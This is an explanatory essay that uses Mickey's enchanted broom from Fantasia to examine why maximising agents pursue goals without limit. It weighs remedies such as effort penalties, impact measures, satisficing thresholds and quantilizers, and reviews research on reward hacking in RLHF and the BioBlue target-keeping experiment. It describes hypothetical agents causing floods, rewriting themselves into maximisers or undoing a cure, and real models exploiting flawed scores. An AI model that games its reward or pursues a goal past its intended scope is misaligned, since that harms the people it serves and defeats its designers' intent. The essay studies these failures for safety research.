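In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching buckets until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this story in a Stanford talk about why it is hard to give an advanced AI system the right goal. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the broom gets a payoff of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, retells the example and points out how limited this goal looks. It concerns a single cauldron, and no amount of water can earn more than 1, so the flood is more surprising than it would be if the broom earned a point for every bucket.

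Yudkowsky and Soares see two mistakes in the objective. One is that the payoff leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. In Soares's slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Mickey's own payoff includes −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. The other is that the broom maximises an expected payoff, which makes the limited goal open-ended:

1. The payoff is an indicator, so the value of a policy is the probability that the cauldron is full.
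2. After filling the cauldron, the broom considers it 99.9% likely to be full. The remaining doubt could come from a slow leak, or from uncertainty about whether "full" means slightly above the brim.
3. More water would raise the probability to 99.99%.
4. The payoff includes no cost for fetching water or for flooding the workshop.
5. The broom therefore fetches more water. The same reasoning then applies at 99.99%.

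### Three assumptions

The argument assumes that the agent really maximises, that some available action still raises the probability, and that the payoff has no penalty for effort or side effects.

The argument also applies to imperfect maximisers, such as a program Soares describes that searches for as long as it can and then takes the best action it has found. Its behaviour can only be as extreme as the actions it considers, so the argument matters more for agents that can think of many actions.

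The second assumption fails in many of the models in earlier sections. A robot on the long path to the flag arrives dry with probability exactly 1, so it cannot raise that probability further. The broom never reaches probability 1, because Yudkowsky takes probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1. His view is plausible for a machine that allows for sensor failure, but less so for a program that treats its model of the world as exact.

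The third assumption makes tiny improvements decisive, as they were for the office robot that ranked patrolling strictly above reward.

### Charging for each bucket

Suppose the designer subtracts 0.00001 from the payoff for every bucket, and the broom can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Probability that the cauldron is full | Buckets | Value after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it and stop | 0.999 | 20 | 0.9988 |
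| Fill it, check and top up | 0.9999 | 25 | 0.99965 |
| Pour all day | 0.99999 | 5,000 | 0.94999 |

With the penalty on each bucket, the broom tops up the cauldron and stops instead of pouring all day. Another 4,975 buckets would add about 0.05 in penalties and raise the probability by only 0.00009. The designer doesn't have to choose the penalty very carefully, because any value between about 0.00000002 and 0.00018 per bucket leads to the same choice.

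But an action that takes little effort can still do damage. If the broom can flood the workshop by opening a sluice, which takes no more effort than carrying one bucket, flooding fills the cauldron with probability 0.99999 and has a value of 0.99998 after the effort penalty. This is now the best policy, and the penalty makes it more attractive because opening a sluice takes less effort than carrying 25 buckets.

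Yudkowsky considers a broader penalty on the agent's total impact on the world, and finds problems with each way of measuring that impact. If the penalty depends on how many things an action disturbs, an agent that learns about gravity will conclude that every movement slightly disturbs everything, so every action gets the same penalty. If the penalty instead depends on how much the world differs from how it would have been had the agent done nothing, an agent that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to ensure the patient dies anyway. The agent could also change the atmosphere in any way without a larger penalty, because any action would make the weather a year from now completely different.

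These objections apply to general measures of impact. A specific penalty for water on the workshop floor avoids them, but it protects only against damage the designer thought of.

### Requiring only 99%

If the broom only has to fill the cauldron with probability at least 0.99, all three policies in the table pass, and so does opening the sluice. The flood is permitted but no longer required, so the outcome depends on how the broom searches for a plan. A broom that tries simple plans first and accepts the first one that passes will fill the cauldron and stop.

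Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that such an agent may be as dangerous as a maximiser if it can rewrite its own program. A maximiser with the same goal does at least as well as the original agent, so the agent can reach its threshold by becoming one, which may also be easier than working out a detailed plan. This shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable policy but not that the agent will choose it, so the title overstates the conclusion.

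In the comments, a reader described a case where the agent seems to have no alternative to becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets 8 if she loses. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally accepts the first offer that is good enough, so she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the 10, which would raise the expected number to exactly 9. However, Sally has this problem only because she applies the threshold to each offer separately. If she applied it to her whole policy, she could plan from the start to refuse the 9.

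Another comment concerns whether the threshold applies to the average or to each run, as with the budgets for travel time. A policy with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces 10 on average, so it meets a target of 9 expected paperclips. Counting at most 9 paperclips per run before taking the average makes this gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximises the capped average has the same problem as the broom, because it can always gain a little by making more certain that it has 9 paperclips.

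A threshold also has to be achievable. If Mickey demanded a probability of 100%, no policy would meet the threshold, and a broom that kept working until it met the threshold would never stop.

### Capping the probability

The designer could also set an upper limit, requiring a probability between 0.99 and 0.9995, but this would not limit the broom's effort or the damage it does. The upper limit rules out topping up the cauldron and pouring all day, because both are too reliable. But the broom could draw lots at the start, do nothing in one run out of 200 and open the sluice in all the others. It would then fill the cauldron with probability 0.995, which is within the limits, and flood the workshop almost every time. The designer therefore needs another rule for choosing among the remaining policies.

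Research on *aspiration-based* agents combines a target with such a rule. The simplest version, in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, makes the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this to several quantities. Its planning algorithm keeps the expected totals of these quantities within a target set, then uses performance and safety criteria to choose a policy. For the broom, the target would rule out very little, so the safety criteria would have to provide nearly all the protection.

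A *quantilizer* instead starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human apprentice might take, and picks at random from the best few percent. Suppose apprentices flood the workshop once in 100,000 attempts. A broom that picks at random from the best 10% of their actions floods it at most once in 10,000, even if flooding scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, which is the main difficulty for an agent that has to do things no human has done.

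### Stopping before the score becomes misleading

Thresholds have another use when the agent's score is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training a language model harder on an imperfect score eventually makes its real quality fall while the score keeps rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces this pattern in an example with five possible outputs:

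| Output | Probability before optimisation | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 |

The average quality starts at 0.31 and rises to about 0.67 as optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Stronger optimisation shifts probability towards d and e, and the average falls to 0.40 and eventually approaches 0.1.

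Quality peaks when the average score is about 0.79, so one could set a threshold there. This works if the model reaches the threshold with the smallest change to its original behaviour. The threshold alone isn't enough, because the model can also pass by always choosing c, which gives a quality of 0.9, or always choosing e, which gives a quality of only 0.1.

A quantilizer that picks from the best 20% would choose among c, d and e in their original proportions, for an average quality of 0.79. But the example's second score gives 0.9 to the worthless output a. Since a makes up half of the base distribution, the best 20% then consists entirely of a, and the quality is 0. The paper finds the same weakness in a method that limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The method reaches a quality of 0.60 under the first score but can fall to 0.04 under the second. Staying close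 to normal behaviour protects much better against scoring errors for rare outputs than for common ones.

Researchers have tried similar limits on language models in several experiments. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) placed a ceiling on the reward in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where a model trains on a score that predicts human preferences. A lower ceiling substantially reduced reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the score. A ceiling wouldn't help with the broom, because its payoff already can't exceed 1.

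*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method for finding the score at which optimisation should stop. The designer first trains a model without restraint and notes the score at which a more trusted evaluator's rating begins to fall. The designer then uses that score as the target in the real training run. The method therefore needs an evaluator that is more reliable than the score, at least until the designer has found the target.

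*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applied a reward threshold while a language model wrote its answers. Raising the threshold for one reward improved the answers by that measure but worsened them by another. The improvement levelled off at high thresholds, and the paper concludes that reaching a threshold is enough.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind is less optimistic about weaker optimisation in general, which it expects to reduce performance too much by restricting good plans along with bad ones. It sees more promise in limiting how far ahead an agent's training rewards it for planning.

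### Does a capable agent have to be a maximiser?

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect capable agents to maximise something. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose could keep paying for rides between the three cities without ever being satisfied. He argues that agents that avoid such mistakes behave as if they were maximising the expected value of some payoff.

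Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes this. A critical reader replied that the theorems' assumptions seem reasonable, including *completeness*, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument doesn't determine which payoff the agent maximises. A broom that carries exactly 20 buckets and stops is maximising a payoff of 1 for carrying exactly 20 buckets. A chess program can play far better than any human while considering only legal moves, so it doesn't seek more computers or try to distract its opponent. Maximising a payoff therefore doesn't imply seeking unlimited resources. An agent does that only if its payoff depends on the state of the world and it is free to affect that state in many ways. Designers often do reward outcomes, because checking whether a cauldron is full is easier than judging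 every step that led there.

A trained agent may also not be maximising the reward from its training. Soares compares training to natural selection, which selected human brains only for passing on genes, yet produced people who use birth control. This weakens the prediction that a broom trained on the cauldron payoff will flood the workshop, but it isn't very reassuring, since the broom could have learned some other open-ended goal. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several goals a future AI system might have, including the ones its developers intended and a distorted version of them. It also suggests that the system might pursue reward itself, because training may reinforce this strategy most.

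Pass/fail training also provides little incentive to raise a success rate from 99.9% to 99.99%. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each task, all 16 succeed in about 98% of cases. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from those cases. It could still learn to double-check its work on difficult tasks, and then do so excessively on easy ones.

In February 2026, Jemal Young's *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* observed that current models, unlike the broom, stop when a task seems finished and don't appear to reason about reducing the remaining uncertainty. A commenter replied that they stop because they lose track during long tasks, and that more capable models with the same values would maximise. Neither Young nor the commenter offers a test that could settle the question. Young considers other routes to open-ended goals more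 realistic, such as training that rewards a growing total with no end point and no penalty for time.

### Experiments with target levels

Some learning algorithms use a target level to decide when to stop exploring. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on *risk-sensitive satisficing*, a rule for agents that repeatedly choose among actions with unknown average rewards. Once the agent finds an action whose average reward is above the target, it stops looking for a better one.

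Under this rule, the agent scores each action by multiplying its share of past choices by its average reward minus the target, then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose two actions have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. With a target of 0.55, only the first action exceeds the target, and its score rises the more the agent uses it, so the agent settles on it. With a target of 0.7, both actions fall short, and using either one more often lowers its score, so the agent keeps switching and takes the worse action about a third of the time, however long it continues. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration fails to settle when the target is too high, and studies how an agent could adjust the target from experience.

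*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes also moved the level up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target if the level was more than 10 units away. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mostly succeeded with a single target.

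With two independent targets, both models sometimes raised one level far above its target after a period of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini started increasing its consumption by five units in most steps and ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. In one step near the end, it consumed 325 units, which gained it 325 points, but it lost about 110,000 points for the excess.

The broom overfills the cauldron because its payoff doesn't penalise the excess. GPT-4o mini was shown a large penalty at every step and continued anyway, so it wasn't maximising the reward it received. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may default to maximising when uncertain, or may copy their own recent actions. Copying seems a good explanation for the regular increases of five. The study ran each model only ten times per task and didn't report how often the failures occurred, so it provides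 little evidence of how common they are, even in these two models.
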